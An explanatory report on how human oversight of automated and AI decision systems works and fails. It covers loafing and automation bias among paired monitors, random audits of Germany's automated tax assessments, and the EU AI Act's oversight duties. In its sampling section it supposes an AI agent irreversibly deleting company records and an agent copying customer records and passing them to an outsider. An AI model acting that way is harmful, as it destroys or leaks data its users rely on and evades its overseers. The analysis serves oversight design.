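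More worryingly, solo participants checked slightly more as the session went on, while members of pairs checked slightly less. The pairs were clearly ahead in the first two of the twelve blocks, but their lead nearly vanished after that. Members of pairs did not report less motivation than solo participants, so a supervisor could not have found the problem by asking how hard they were trying.

### Expecting individual feedback

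Cymek followed this up with two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which also counted the failures people found. Some participants worked alone. Others worked in pairs and understood that only the team's performance would count. A third group also worked in pairs but expected to hear afterwards how each of them had done.

Pair members who did not expect individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected feedback performed about as well as people working alone, so the second person improved the team's results. The promise of feedback was enough to make this difference, since the feedback itself was not due until the experiment was over.

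It may seem odd that losing a quarter of each person's performance can cancel the contribution of a whole extra person. Let p be the share of faults that someone finds alone, and let k be the fraction of that performance they keep in a pair. If their misses are independent, the pair finds

1 − (1 − kp)²

of the faults. This is better than one person alone only if p is below (2k − 1)/k². With k at 0.75, the break-even point is 89%. A pair of people who would each find 90% alone therefore finds slightly less than 90% together, while a pair who would each find 50% alone still finds 61%. If k falls to a half, the second person never helps. Loafing does the most damage to teams of good checkers, who had little room for improvement to begin with.

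### When both people believe the same machine

A second person may also add little for reasons other than loafing. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that people make with automated aids. In an omission error, they miss a problem because the aid did not point it out. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or even though other instruments contradict it.

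Both kinds of error were common when Skitka's group gave 80 students a simplified flight simulation. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the researchers had told them the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

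At that rate, two people judging independently would both accept only about 43% of the wrong instructions. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to make either kind of error. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omissions. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction at least gives a wary person something to question.

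Cymek and colleagues point out that the crew study did not measure how much each member monitored. The crews may have loafed, or both members may have looked and believed the same misleading aid. The distinction matters because individual feedback could restore effort but would not give anyone better information. Two reviewers who judge an AI agent's work by reading the agent's own summary will share any errors in it, however hard they try.

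### One check after another

In many workplaces the second check comes after the first, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram in turn. Cymek and Manzey tested this arrangement in 2022 with another simulated chemical plant, and *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarizes the results. When the second inspector could not see the first one's verdicts, neither loafed. When the second inspector could see the verdicts and the first was nearly always right, the second checked much less and missed more defects. The second inspectors did not put the effort they saved into their other work. In both conditions, two inspectors together still found more defects than one.

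Cymek then gave participants a single task with nothing else to attend to. They searched blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a letter E among similar-looking Fs. Only one image in ten contained an E. In a blind version with 60 participants, people working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, more than the 64% expected from two independent people. In a second version, the second inspector saw marks that Cymek had scripted to look like a partner's. These inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image, less than the 9 seconds first inspectors spent but not significantly less than people working alone. When the script left all nine targets in the last quarter unmarked, they found about as many as people working alone.

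These results are much more encouraging than those from the control room, perhaps partly because the letter task was hard and one person missed plenty that another could find. Being unable to see each other's checks cannot be the whole explanation, because the partners in the 2016 control room couldn't either, and they still loafed. Those partners worked at the same time, while the inspectors worked in turn, but nobody has yet shown why that should matter.

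The first checker's reliability probably matters too. Cymek describes an older experiment on proofreading in which the second person spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one. In another experiment, researchers told second inspectors of copper components that their colleague was very experienced, but the inspectors could see that the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws, and they kept up their effort.

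Two checkers also produce two sets of false alarms. In the blind letter search, pairs made 3.0 false alarms on average and solo inspectors 1.6. What this costs depends on the rule for disagreements. Take two independent reviewers who each miss 16% of wrong decisions and block 16% of sound ones:

| Rule | Wrong decisions let through, of 1,000 | Sound decisions blocked, of 99,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 160 | 15,840 |
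| Either of two can block | 26 | 29,146 |
| Both must agree to block | 294 | 2,534 |

An organisation that is mainly worried about missing problems should let either reviewer block an action. Requiring both to agree suits cases where acting on a false alarm would do more harm. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. The best-known real use of double reading is in mammography, where Cymek cites some studies that found a small gain in cancers detected, one that found no difference, and one in which extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

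### A robot as the first checker

People are especially tempted to rely on a machine partner when it is reliable. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other group believed that an industrial robot arm had inspected the boards first and marked the defects, but the researchers had prepared the marks. The marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, and the five unmarked defects all appeared in the last quarter of the session.

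Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3, so the miss rate rose from about 15% to 34%. Yet the two groups uncovered similar areas of the boards, took about the same time and rated their effort equally high. A company that measured its reviewers by minutes spent or screens opened would have missed the difference. The researchers suggest that people in the robot group looked at the defects without properly taking them in.

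Social loafing may not explain this. By the last quarter, the robot group had checked 240 images with no unmarked defects, and people tend to miss things they rarely encounter. Five defects per person is also a small sample. For someone overseeing AI, the cause may not matter much, since a reliable system both makes few errors and gives people a reason to relax.

### Whether more checkers can make things worse

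After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards on its nuclear sites. In *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could reduce security. His best-known reason is loafing, which he calls social shirking. Bunn (2004) explains in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that in Sagan's calculation, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each of n guards has effectiveness e, the effectiveness of the whole force is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

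Bunn replied that the result depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount. If each new guard instead multiplies everybody's effectiveness by 0.85, the collapse disappears:

| Guards | Each guard, Sagan | Whole force, Sagan | Whole force, Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 91% |

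Bunn's version is more believable, since many well-guarded sites have far more than six guards and presumably benefit from the extra ones. But he had no data to settle the question, and the monitoring experiments do not settle it either. In the simulated control room, each person did 19 points worse with a partner, a slightly larger drop than Sagan assumed. In the blind letter search, adding a partner did not make individuals perform worse. None of these experiments added a third person.

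Sagan's other two reasons apply even when nobody is lazy. One is that an extra component can make all the others fail. In an example that Farnam Street reproduces, he assumes that 40% of aircraft engine failures destroy the other engines too. If we assume for simplicity that each engine fails on 1% of flights, a plane that can fly on any one of its engines would crash on 1% of flights with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. Similarly, an extra guard could be working for the attackers, and an extra reviewer with access to confidential records could leak them.

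The last reason is that people take more risks when they believe they have a backup. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger* at first supported postponing its 1986 launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that the rocket joint had a second seal, but the cold disabled both seals and the shuttle exploded.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force using Sagan's three mechanisms. Adding guards could reduce security because of infiltrators. Shirking wasted guards and made the infiltrators' effect worse, and overconfidence left the force more vulnerable to them. The simulation assumes Sagan's hypotheses, so it cannot test them, but it suggests that shirking is more likely to waste the money spent on an extra checker than to make that checker harmful.

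### Team designs that survive the evidence

The evidence on loafing among monitors has gaps. Cymek worked on most of the experiments, and most of the participants were students who took part for about an hour, next to a stranger they could not talk to. Real operators can ask a colleague to take another look, or talk each other out of a justified worry. A plant operator also has more reason to check than a student paid 15 euros. But people in a laboratory know that somebody is watching. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Onnasch predicts larger losses in long, routine shifts with little feedback. That seems plausible, but she and her colleagues did not test it.

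The 2018 experiments give the most direct support to making individual results traceable. An organisation could record who reviewed each decision and tell reviewers they will see their own scores. The scores should count errors caught, because the robot study shows that time and clicks reveal little. If real errors are too rare to count, the organisation can plant some, as Reid and colleagues recommend for AI agents. Bunn similarly wanted data from exercises in which mock attackers test a site's guards.

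Blind second checks also work fairly well if reviewers record a verdict before they see anyone else's. They also make it possible to estimate how many errors both people missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 errors in a batch, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's errors, so if their misses are independent, the 50 are probably about half of all the errors. The total would then be about 100, of which the two reviewers have found 80. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, the true total will be higher.

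The case for separate duties is less direct. Cymek reviews earlier research which found that people loafed less when they felt their contribution was not merely a duplicate. But dividing the work also means that a second person no longer checks each trial. If two operators split the 144 trials in the simulated plant and each checked 78% of their share, they would cover 112, fewer than the 125 that the loafing pairs checked. To match that, they would have to check 87% of their share, which might be possible with half as many chambers to watch, though nobody has tried it. Separate duties make more sense when the two people have different information, as on the frigate, where the officer of the watch could see from the bridge what people in the operations room could not.

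In all of these designs except separate duties, the organisation pays two people to look at the same thing. For the system that makes 100,000 decisions a day, a second two-minute review of each decision would raise the number of reviewers from 556 to 1,112. Few organisations could afford a second review for more than a small share of decisions.

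## Random checks of automated tax assessments in Germany

A tax administration that receives millions of returns a year cannot carefully review each one. Since January 2017, German law has let tax offices issue income tax assessments entirely by machine, on condition that officials fully review a random selection of returns. State auditors have since examined how officials carry out these reviews and found poor results.

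### What the law requires

An assessment is the formal decision on how much tax somebody owes. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, Germany's general tax law, lets tax offices issue, correct or withdraw one by purely automated means, as long as nothing about the case calls for an official. Section 88(5) lets them use a risk management system, software that picks out the returns that need human attention. It sets four minimum conditions:

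- A random selection must send enough cases to officials for full review.
- Officials must review whatever the system flags as needing a check.
- Officials must be able to choose cases for full review themselves.
- The administration must regularly check whether the system achieves its aims.

The law does not define how many cases are enough. Rhineland-Palatinate, a state in western Germany, selected 3% of returns until it adopted the other states' rate of 2% from the 2018 tax year. The figures come from *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state's audit court, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz. The state's tax offices make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2% is about 26,000 full reviews.

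The law also forbids publishing details of the system if this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. Outsiders therefore disagree about what kind of software it uses. The University of Antwerp describes it as machine learning, and Braun Binder (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, presumes that it uses some form of AI and considers controlling it the greatest challenge. Bavaria's auditors describe a filter made of rules and thresholds. A random sample works in either case, because a reviewer can compare a return with tax law without knowing how the software reached its result.

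### One return on its way through the filter

When a taxpayer in Bavaria files a return electronically, software compares the figures with data the tax administration already holds and applies its rules and thresholds, according to the Bavarian audit court's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2022* (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, 2022). If the return triggers no rule, the software can issue the assessment without any official seeing what the taxpayer declared.

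Now suppose she reports rental income for the first time. New items and large changes from the previous year are typical triggers, so the system attaches a note and sends the return to an official, who is normally supposed to check only the rental income. If the random selection picks her return, however, the official has to review all of it, whatever the filter found.

A return can also reach an official in other ways. The nurse can add information in a free-text field for an official to read. An official who knows from earlier years that her travel claims need watching can store a warning that blocks automatic assessment. Officials also sort taxpayers into three risk classes. High-risk and medium-risk returns go through the regular filter, and high-risk ones are also marked for an intensive check. Low-risk returns go through a minimum filter, which differs mainly in its thresholds and tolerances.

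In 2024, tax offices across Germany issued 16.7% of income tax assessments without human involvement, up from 12.9% in 2022, according to *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Bundesregierung, 2025), the federal government's answer to parliamentary questions. In the state of Baden-Württemberg, the 2024 share was 15.93%, according to *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg, 2025). That is about 750,000 of the state's 4.7 million income tax cases.

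Bavaria's figures look much higher than the national ones, but the two are probably not comparable. In 2020, 37.3% of Bavaria's 5.3 million returns passed the filter without a note. A press summary by the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof describes nearly two million returns a year as fully processed by machine, but according to the full report, a return without a note qualifies for automatic assessment only under certain conditions.

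Most returns still go to a person, but that person sees only a few flagged points in each. In 2020, about 4,700 Bavarian officials handled more than 8 million notes on 3.3 million returns, or roughly 700 flagged returns each.

### Why risk flags are not enough

A rule-based filter can catch an error only if one of its rules covers it. Suppose the nurse lives 13 kilometres from her hospital but has claimed 31 kilometres for years. A rule that compares her claim with last year's won't flag it. If no other rule covers the distance, an official who checks only flagged points will miss the error, but one who reviews the whole return and looks up the route will find it.

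By counting how many flagged returns they corrected, officials can learn how many of the filter's alarms were false, but not how many errors it missed. For example, a filter might flag 10,000 of 100,000 returns, and officials might find errors in 4,000 of them. If 500 of the other 90,000 returns contain errors, the filter missed 11% of all returns with errors. If 9,000 do, it missed 69%. The officials' results on the flagged returns would be the same in both cases. A full review of 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged returns would distinguish them, since officials would find about 6 returns with errors in the first case and about 100 in the second.

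The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof treats the random cases as the basis for evaluating the system because they are the only cases that officials have to examine intensively and independently of the filter.

The checks have to be thorough, and the returns have to be selected at random. If officials picked returns that looked suspicious, they would find more errors per hour but could not infer how common errors are in the rest. Random selection also gives dishonest taxpayers no pattern to learn. The tax office in Rhineland-Palatinate tells its staff that the random cases serve prevention as well as quality control. The deterrent is modest, since if 2% of returns are selected each year, a taxpayer has about an 18% chance of being selected at least once in ten years.

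### The arithmetic of a random sample

If a share p of all decisions is wrong, a randomly chosen decision is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose one decision in a thousand is wrong, so p is 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 cases then has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

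The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the error rate when reviewers find no errors in a sample of n cases. The 95% upper limit is the error rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding no errors, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small error rates, p is close to 3/n. After 1,000 cases without an error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 wrong decisions in a million.

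Neither formula includes the total number of decisions, so as long as the sample is a small part of that total, 3,000 cases are about as informative for a system that makes ten million decisions as for one that makes 100,000. This makes sampling attractive for very busy systems, where checking every decision would take hundreds of reviewers.

But the formulas assume that reviewers recognise every error in front of them. If they overlook a share m of the errors, they find errors at a rate of p(1 − m) instead of p. The chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − p(1 − m))ⁿ, and the upper limit after a clean sample rises to about 3/(n(1 − m)). With an error rate of 0.1%, the effect is as follows:

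| Errors the reviewer overlooks | Chance of finding at least one in 1,000 cases | Chance of finding at least one in 3,000 cases | Upper limit if 3,000 cases appear clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 39% | 78% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 18% | 45% | 0.5% |

An organisation that does not know how many errors its reviewers miss will wrongly use the top row instead of a lower one. A bigger sample does not solve this, because if reviewers miss 80% of errors, even 26,000 reviews will give a precise estimate that is only one-fifth of the true error rate. To correct the estimate, the organisation has to measure m, for instance with blind second reviews or planted errors.

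Reviewers may also miss some kinds of error far more often than others. An official who checks only the points the filter flagged may check them very well and still miss every error the filter missed. For testing the filter, m is then 100% and the random sample is useless.

Even with perfect reviewers, a 1% sample leaves 99% of the wrong decisions uncorrected, so most of the benefit depends on what people do with the findings. Automation makes the findings more useful, because a missing or faulty rule tends to cause the same mistake in every similar case. If reviewers discover that the filter accepts implausible commuting distances, programmers can add a rule for future returns, and officials can search past returns for the same problem. Joint working groups of the German federal and state governments decide on such changes to the filter, relying largely on data from the random cases.

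### How officials in Rhineland-Palatinate handled the random cases

The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz visited four tax offices and examined 1,164 assessments of 468 taxpayers, including 488 assessments from the random selection. The auditors found defects in 293 of the 488, or 60%. On balance, the offices had set the tax on the 488 assessments more than €175,000 too low, or about €360 per assessment. They had also not adequately checked taxable income and deductions worth almost €2.1 million.

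The 60% is better read as the share of supposedly full reviews that were not full than as the share of taxpayers who received a wrong bill. The auditors counted mistakes that definitely or possibly affected the tax, but also cases in which the official had not properly established the facts. Their most damaging finding, which they did not quantify, was that they could see no difference in scope or depth between reviews of the random cases and reviews of ordinary ones, where officials only had to work through the notes. If so, the state was paying for a random sample and learning very little from it about what its filter missed.

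The details support this reading. German taxpayers now send in few receipts and mostly keep them in case the tax office asks, so a full review should often involve enquiries. Officials made enquiries in only one in five randomly selected cases. They left out simple checks, such as verifying the distance to work or the number of days travelled, even when the figures looked doubtful.

The records were also unreliable. In almost 40% of the cases the auditors examined, officials had not correctly recorded what the taxpayer declared. They often entered amounts under the wrong code and did not mark where they had changed a figure. Anyone who later evaluated the filter could therefore not distinguish the taxpayer's original claim from the official's correction, although the sample should measure the difference between them.

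The auditors blamed a lack of instructions. National guidance required only an in-depth check, and the state's own rules required officials to review the whole case but made the extent of their enquiries depend on the circumstances. Habit probably played a part too, although the auditors did not test this. Officials who are told all year to check only what the software flags will find it hard to distrust it for one return in fifty. A random case without notes also looks like one that reliable software has already cleared, and the experiments on complacency suggest that people check such cases less carefully.

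The court wanted rules that left less room for interpretation. It wanted officials to review the whole return, including items with small amounts, ask for the necessary documents and record their reasoning. They should not accept a claim merely because it was credible and plausible. The court also wanted section heads in the tax offices to sign off on the random cases.

The state tax office replied that it had trained its staff since the law changed, that officials had handled most of the audited cases before this training, and that they now corrected more returns. This is some evidence of improvement, but the increase could also mean that taxpayers made more errors. The office agreed to reconsider its instructions. It rejected the sign-off because it did not fit a national scheme for signing rights still being prepared.

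The tax office and the court also disagreed about how to use the results. The office mainly analysed the average extra tax that the random cases brought in. The court thought this average had little value because it did not show why officials had changed the assessments. For example, a programmer could not tell from an average gain of €50 whether the filter needed a new rule on commuting or on rent. The court asked for a detailed study of enough individual cases, but the office maintained that its evaluations were adequate.

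The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) examined the risk classes, which are one way for officials to pass their knowledge to the filter. It covered 2,256 assessments of 594 taxpayers at four other tax offices. According to central data for those offices, officials had changed the class in only 102 of the 1,906 assessments where a review was due, or 5.4%. The tax office explained that people are usually either trustworthy or not, so their class seldom needs to change. That may be true, but nobody could check it because officials did not have to record that they had reviewed a class. The office therefore could not tell whether an official had deliberately left a class unchanged or had never reviewed it.

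### Bavaria and three years of replies

The Bavarian auditors had two sets of random cases, one from the state tax office's internal inspections between 2018 and 2020 and the other from the court's own audit of deductions for maintenance payments.

| Who checked the reviews | Random cases | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz | 488 | 60% |
| Bavarian tax office, internal inspections | 349 | 34% |
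| Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof | 20 | 80% |

These shares are not comparable enough to rank. The last one comes from 20 cases, so its 95% range runs from about 56% to 94%. All 20 involved a deduction that the court had singled out for audit. The tax office's own inspectors may have been more lenient than outside auditors, or may have looked for different faults. But even by the lowest figure, a third of the reviews meant to test the filter were deficient. According to the Rhineland-Palatinate report, earlier audits in Bavaria and Berlin had similar findings.

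Bavarian instructions let each official decide how thoroughly to investigate a random case, taking economy into account. The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, Bavaria's supreme audit office, argued that the review of cases used to test a system cannot depend on individual discretion, and that attempts to fix the problem by raising awareness had failed. It pointed to North Rhine-Westphalia, where some tax offices have quality-assurance units for the random cases. According to the national working group on the filter, those units review the cases meticulously and make useful suggestions for changing the filter.

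The court also found that nobody recorded whether the filter's notes led to more or less tax. The administration had planned software to do this since at least 2015. In the court's view, the system was evaluated only in part, which did not meet the legal requirement. The finance ministry replied that the states continuously evaluated and improved the system. The system kept running, since an audit court cannot order a tax office to stop using it.

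Officials' own knowledge did not make up for this shortfall. The court looked up 88 taxpayers whose tax fraud investigations had ended in 2019. Only three were in the high-risk class, and another four had a stored warning. Five were in the low-risk class, whose returns go through the minimum filter. Use of the low-risk class also varied widely, from zero to 62.5% of cases across 507 units that handle employees' returns.

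The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) describes what happened next. In May 2022 the state parliament asked the government to fix the defects. The ministry had promised to consider quality-assurance teams, but in November 2022 it rejected them, saying there was no evidence from across the states that they improved the reviews. The court answered that such evidence could hardly exist when only North Rhine-Westphalia had the teams.

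Bavaria could have produced the evidence itself by setting up teams in a few randomly chosen tax offices and asking inspectors to compare the teams' reviews with those from other offices, without telling them which were which. The ministry chose training instead. After parliament's budget committee pressed it again, the ministry reported in November 2024 that it had discussed the random cases at a conference of senior officials and in various courses to make the tax offices more aware of them.

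The court then said that the ministry had taken up its recommendations and largely met its concerns. This was a surprisingly mild conclusion, given that the court had dismissed awareness-raising as a failure in 2022. Neither the court nor the ministry published a new fault rate, so it is unclear whether the reviews improved.

### Decisions that suit a sampling audit

The German experience supports improving the reviews more than abandoning random sampling. Income tax is well suited to sampling because tax offices make millions of similar decisions, the law provides a standard for judging them, and the office can usually collect or refund the money if someone finds a mistake in time. Much the same is true of an AI system that sorts customer complaints or checks expense claims. Its operator could learn a good deal from reviewing 1,000 random cases a month if the reviewers worked from the original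 documents and recorded their own answers before seeing the system's.

The operator would have to start again after any major change to the system, because a new model may make mistakes that don't appear in a sample of the old one's decisions.

Sampling is much less useful when a single error can do great harm. Suppose an AI agent irreversibly deletes a company's records in one task out of a million. A random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 0.1% chance of including such a case. Reviewers would have to read about three million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and they would see it only after the records were gone.

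It is harder to judge how well random checks work against deliberate cheating. They have an advantage over risk flags alone, because a cheat who has worked out the filter's rules still cannot avoid a random draw. If the cheat files 50 false returns, a 2% sample has a 64% chance of picking at least one. But a cheat who needs only one false return to succeed has a 98% chance of escaping selection, and a reviewer may well be fooled by a carefully disguised return.

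With AI agents, the auditor also has to decide whether to sample individual actions or whole tasks. In the earlier example, an agent copies customer records at one step and shares them with an outsider much later. If the auditor draws 1% of individual actions at random, the chance of drawing both steps is one in ten thousand. Drawing 1% of whole tasks raises that chance to one in a hundred, but the reviewer then has to read every step of each sampled task.

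## Institutional oversight in law and policy proposals

German law requires tax officials to check their software by fully reviewing a random selection of returns. The European Union's AI Act, which covers many more kinds of system, lists what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do but does not prescribe a single method. Several scholars doubt that people can do these things reliably. These scholars would rely more on institutional oversight, with decisions made before a system enters use and checks afterwards.

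### What Article 14 requires

According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the Act's high-risk systems include those used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

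Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people whom the deployer assigns to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
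- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Understanding, monitoring and interpreting the system provide what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, while overriding or stopping it requires what they call causal power. The Act qualifies the whole list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

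A stop button is harder to provide than it sounds, because the system has to halt safely. If someone stops an AI agent while it is moving customer accounts to a new database, thousands of accounts could be left half moved. The provider would have to build in a way to finish or undo the current step.

The duty on automation bias is probably the weakest, because knowing about a bias does not remove it. In Skitka's experiments, training people about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in a 2025 paper that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how much time the person reading it has for each case.

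Article 14 requires people to check every output before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces from a street camera against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may work for different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This exception is significant because a false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

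The rule reduces false matches but also causes more true ones to be rejected, because either reviewer can block a match. If each reviewer had an error rate of 16% and their errors were independent, the pair would confirm only 2.6% of false matches but reject 29% of true ones. This is sensible when a false match can lead to an arrest. But the errors are unlikely to be independent if both reviewers look at the same blurred image. The word "separately" also does not clearly prevent the second reviewer from seeing the first one's verdict, although the experiments on paired checkers suggest that blind checks are safer.

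### Duties that already work at system level

Other articles of the Act rely less on a single person staying alert. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its sale, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor an AI system's operation and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the public authority. The Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it exists, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other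 AI systems.

Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applications, and a large employer changes the layout of its payslips. The system misreads the new layout and scores the employer's staff too low. A loan officer who sees two of these applications may notice nothing odd, but the logs would show that refusals among this employer's staff had risen from 20% to 60% in a week. The bank could then suspend the system, and the provider could warn other banks. This doesn't require anyone to follow each decision, but someone has to think of comparing applicants by employer.

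This chain of oversight has weaknesses. Deployers monitor a system according to the provider's instructions, so they may not look for a risk that the provider overlooked. Article 72 calls for providers to use data from deployers but does not itself oblige deployers to send any. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for harm that takes time to appear. To find out whether its hiring software favours the wrong candidates, a company may have to follow new employees for a year or more. The Act requires a longer period where the system's purpose calls for one, but the deployer has to recognise when this applies.

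Most of these duties do not apply yet. Amendments in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the parts of the Act that contain Articles 12, 14 and 26 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the human oversight duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns products with their own EU safety rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same August date for the full roll-out of the Act's main provisions. The Commission must publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which could leave some providers only three months to follow it.

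### Green's case against relying on overseers

A more basic objection is that governments should not count on overseers at all until they have evidence that oversight works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, made this argument while the AI Act was still a proposal. By human oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision, which is close to per-decision review. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for it, and sorted them by approach:

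| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Adding a token human step avoids the restriction |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People often override the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients rarely help |

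The counts cover only the documents Green found through searches, academic papers and news stories, not the world's laws in general. Ten of those documents concern two controversial American risk assessment tools, or types of tool. His argument depends more on the research about what overseers do than on these counts.

That research describes people trusting algorithms too much and also overriding them badly. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes led them to trust wrong recommendations more. Green also reports a contrary study, in which child welfare staff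 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He thinks some improvement is possible, for instance if people record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's.

Much of this evidence concerns average accuracy, which is only one purpose of oversight. Suppose staff override 300 of an algorithm's 10,000 decisions and are wrong in 200 of those cases, making the agency less accurate. The agency may still be right to want these overrides if the 100 good ones protect several children from serious danger and the 200 bad ones mostly lead to unnecessary visits. Green's evidence justifies testing overseers before relying on them, but it does not show that they are useless in every job.

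Green also argues that ineffective oversight makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green replies that a tool is useless if it isn't allowed to change any decision, and that if it does change decisions, reminding judges of their discretion is not enough scrutiny.

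Human oversight can also shift blame to the person nearest the mistake. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software and the police chief both blamed the officers, and the chief called the investigation sloppy. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

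Green adds that even perfect overseers would not solve every problem. They could correct facial recognition's false matches, but they could not make the technology acceptable where people object to the surveillance itself. Good overseers would also make such a system easier to defend.

### Justification and democratic approval

Green would replace the blanket requirement for human oversight with a two-stage process. In the first stage, a government agency would have to justify the algorithm in a written report covering whether its use crosses a "red line" (such as violating fundamental rights), how much individual judgement the decision needs, and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

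Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone where the decision follows clear rules and the algorithm is trustworthy. He would have people decide without the algorithm where the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, he would have people decide by default, and the agency would add the algorithm only if research shows that it helps. His proposal therefore allows more automation than its title suggests, and might well let an algorithm handle a simple tax assessment.

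If the agency planned to combine people and an algorithm, it would also have to test the combination. Researchers would first watch members of the public use the algorithm in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then test the officials who would use it in practice. The agency could go ahead only if these experiments suggested that the algorithm improved decisions and that people could do the oversight required of them.

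Afterwards, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's local model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure they already follow for new regulations, which is to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them.

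This process makes the people who choose the system responsible for it before it harms anyone. It may also keep a useless system out of service. But it cannot detect a failure that begins after the vote. If the bank in the earlier example were a public lender, its report could be accurate and the council's approval sensible, but the scores would still become inaccurate when the payslips changed.

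Updates create a similar problem. Suppose the experiments, the report and the public review take nine months, and the vendor replaces the underlying model every six months. By the time the council votes, the version the researchers tested is no longer in use.

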